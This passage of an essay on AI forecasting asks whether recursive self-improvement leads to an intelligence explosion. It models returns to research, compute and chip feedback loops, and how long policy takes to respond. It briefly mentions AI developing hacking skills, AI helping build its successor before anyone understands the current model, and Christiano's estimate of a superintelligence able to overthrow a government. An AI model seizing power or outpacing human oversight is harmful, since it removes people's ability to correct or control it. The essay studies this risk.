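How explosive progress would look depends on r. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the stock of chips is fixed. With an r of 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, a thousandfold gain in efficiency cuts the time each doubling takes by 44%, which could pass for an ordinary good decade in computing. With an r of 3.6, the top of their range, the same gain cuts the time by 92%, which would be hard to miss.

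The first signs would appear inside the companies, where comparable improvements would take less time even though staff and chips grew no faster than before, and the next generation of models would shorten that time again. Outsiders might notice models improving at unfamiliar work without new training data for it. Forecasters should then raise their probability of an explosion, which was near one half in Tadepalli's simulations. They should also expect a shorter wait between a superhuman AI researcher and AI that is better than experts in every field. The expected date of the superhuman researcher would move less, since many already expect one soon.

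### If findings add up but returns fall below 1

Progress would still jump when AI took over research, because companies could run far more AI researchers than they can hire human ones. After that, on fixed chips, each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last. In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. At the rate of tenfold a year that Genewein and colleagues give for chips, spending and algorithms combined, a thirtyfold gain equals about a year and a half of recent progress, well short of the three years in Davidson and Houlden's forecast.

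Growing compute changes the outcome. In the Jones model with AI researchers, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to C^λ A^(λ−β). If r is below 1, this rate settles at a constant level once the growth in compute C offsets the growing difficulty of research:

growth rate of A = r/(1 − r) × growth rate of C

If r is 0.7 and compute doubles every year, efficiency grows about fivefold a year, and effective compute, the product of the two, grows about tenfold. If r is 0.5, effective compute grows fourfold. Progress can therefore stay fast for years without an explosion, but it depends on investment, and halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve the growth rate of efficiency too. Investment is continuing for now. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are getting about a third of the compute coming online in 2026.

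AI could also help make the chips. Forethought estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs, and 80% for AI and robots that build more chips. These figures assume that regulation and other human constraints don't interfere. Forethought adds the loops' r values together, so software with an r of 0.7 and chip design with an r of about 4 would total well over 1. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for these two loops combined and 90% for all three. New factories take years to build, though, so an explosion that depends on them would probably come later and give more warning.

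Rising research costs are not enough to show that returns (r) are below 1. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Like Thorstad's examples, this is compatible with an r above 1. It would be clearer evidence of an r below 1 if AI-run research slowed down whenever the supply of chips grew more slowly.

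Such a slowdown should lower the odds of AI that beats experts at everything before 2028, and make Patel's prediction of six years of progress in one year much less likely. The date for a superhuman AI researcher could stay the same. Erdil's 2040 median for full automation would look more plausible, though fast chip growth could bring that date forward.

### If AI research ability compounds but other abilities lag

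A company could have a superhuman AI researcher and still need people to edit its videos, because skills outside research would depend on training material from experts. Mowshowitz expects this stage to be short, because a company could use its AI researchers to build an AI that does everything else. That works if the AI researchers find ways for models to learn from less material. Suppose a model needs 16,000 expert-written tasks to master a profession. If AI researchers halve that number every six months, it needs only 1,000 after two years. If the number never falls, the hundredth profession still takes 16,000 tasks, however good the AI has become at research.

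The early signs would be faster research and rapidly falling pretraining loss, while AI kept improving at freelance work and office jobs at about the same pace as before. Spending on expert-written training material would also keep rising. Forecasters could then keep their dates for a superhuman AI researcher but should lower the 35–65% estimate, because it covers virtually all tasks. Erdil's 20% should also fall, because it is for AI more competent than any human expert. If models began to master new professions from far fewer examples, both estimates should go back up.

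The lag would give only limited protection. An AI that is worse at law than a good lawyer could still be better than any person at finding weaknesses in software, and could help its developer build the next model before anyone understood the current one.

### If progress spreads only horizontally

AI research would then be another domain that developers pay to improve. They might automate much of it by buying enough training material, but that would not make the next domain cheaper to improve. Capability would grow with spending, and each new skill would improve separately.

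invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes how suppliers of training environments divide the economy into sectors and then into narrower and narrower specialities, such as cross-border leveraged buyouts within private equity. The post puts this industry at $10 billion and suggests it could reach $100 billion in a few years. Tenfold spending would cover ten times as many skills a year if the cost per skill stayed the same, or five times as many if the cost doubled.

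At that rate, AI could change a large part of office work within a few years without an intelligence explosion. Dangerous abilities could also develop without one. A company that pays to train a model in computer security gets a model that is better at breaking into computers, whether or not the training also improves its research.

In a 2025 article in Interconnects, Lambert suggested watching for companies to use a shrinking share of their compute for research and a growing share for inference, which means running finished models. He reasoned that if a little more research compute brought extremely rapid progress, serving customers would be a much lower priority. This shift is now harder to interpret because AI research itself uses a lot of inference. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer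 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. A company could therefore shift compute to inference because AI had become more useful to its researchers. A better test is whether models improve at skills they weren't trained for.

If AI advances don't build on each other, forecasters should expect capability to follow investment. A superhuman AI researcher might still arrive in 2027 if companies concentrated their spending on research skills, but AI better than experts at virtually everything would take much longer. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) still calls his view moderate. He accepts that thousands of agents now do fairly productive work at the leading laboratories, but thinks the culture around those companies amplifies every concern about AI. He recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted.

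### Whether the explosion question matters

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's sceptical posts on his blog, says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

A government that prepared only for an intelligence explosion could miss harm from AI systems that improve at a steady pace. Even if returns to AI research were below 1, too low for an explosion, AI could still improve tenfold a year in effective compute. Narrow training can also produce dangerous skills.

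But the speed of progress determines how much time people have to respond. Suppose a new model reveals a danger, and a government needs a year to pass and enforce a law against it. At the recent pace, AI would make one year's worth of progress before the law took effect. In the scenario to which Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance, it would make more than three years' worth, measured at the recent pace. At the pace Patel expects, it would advance as much as from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and the law might be about systems that nobody uses any more.

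For this reason, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wants companies to stop improving frontier algorithms until their security and their methods for aligning AI are ready. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

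A response also has to work if the explosion comes late or never. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 explosion would leave, or if it has no fallback for slower progress. A short emergency pause might help with a 2027 explosion, while years of steady improvement would call for lasting rules and institutions.
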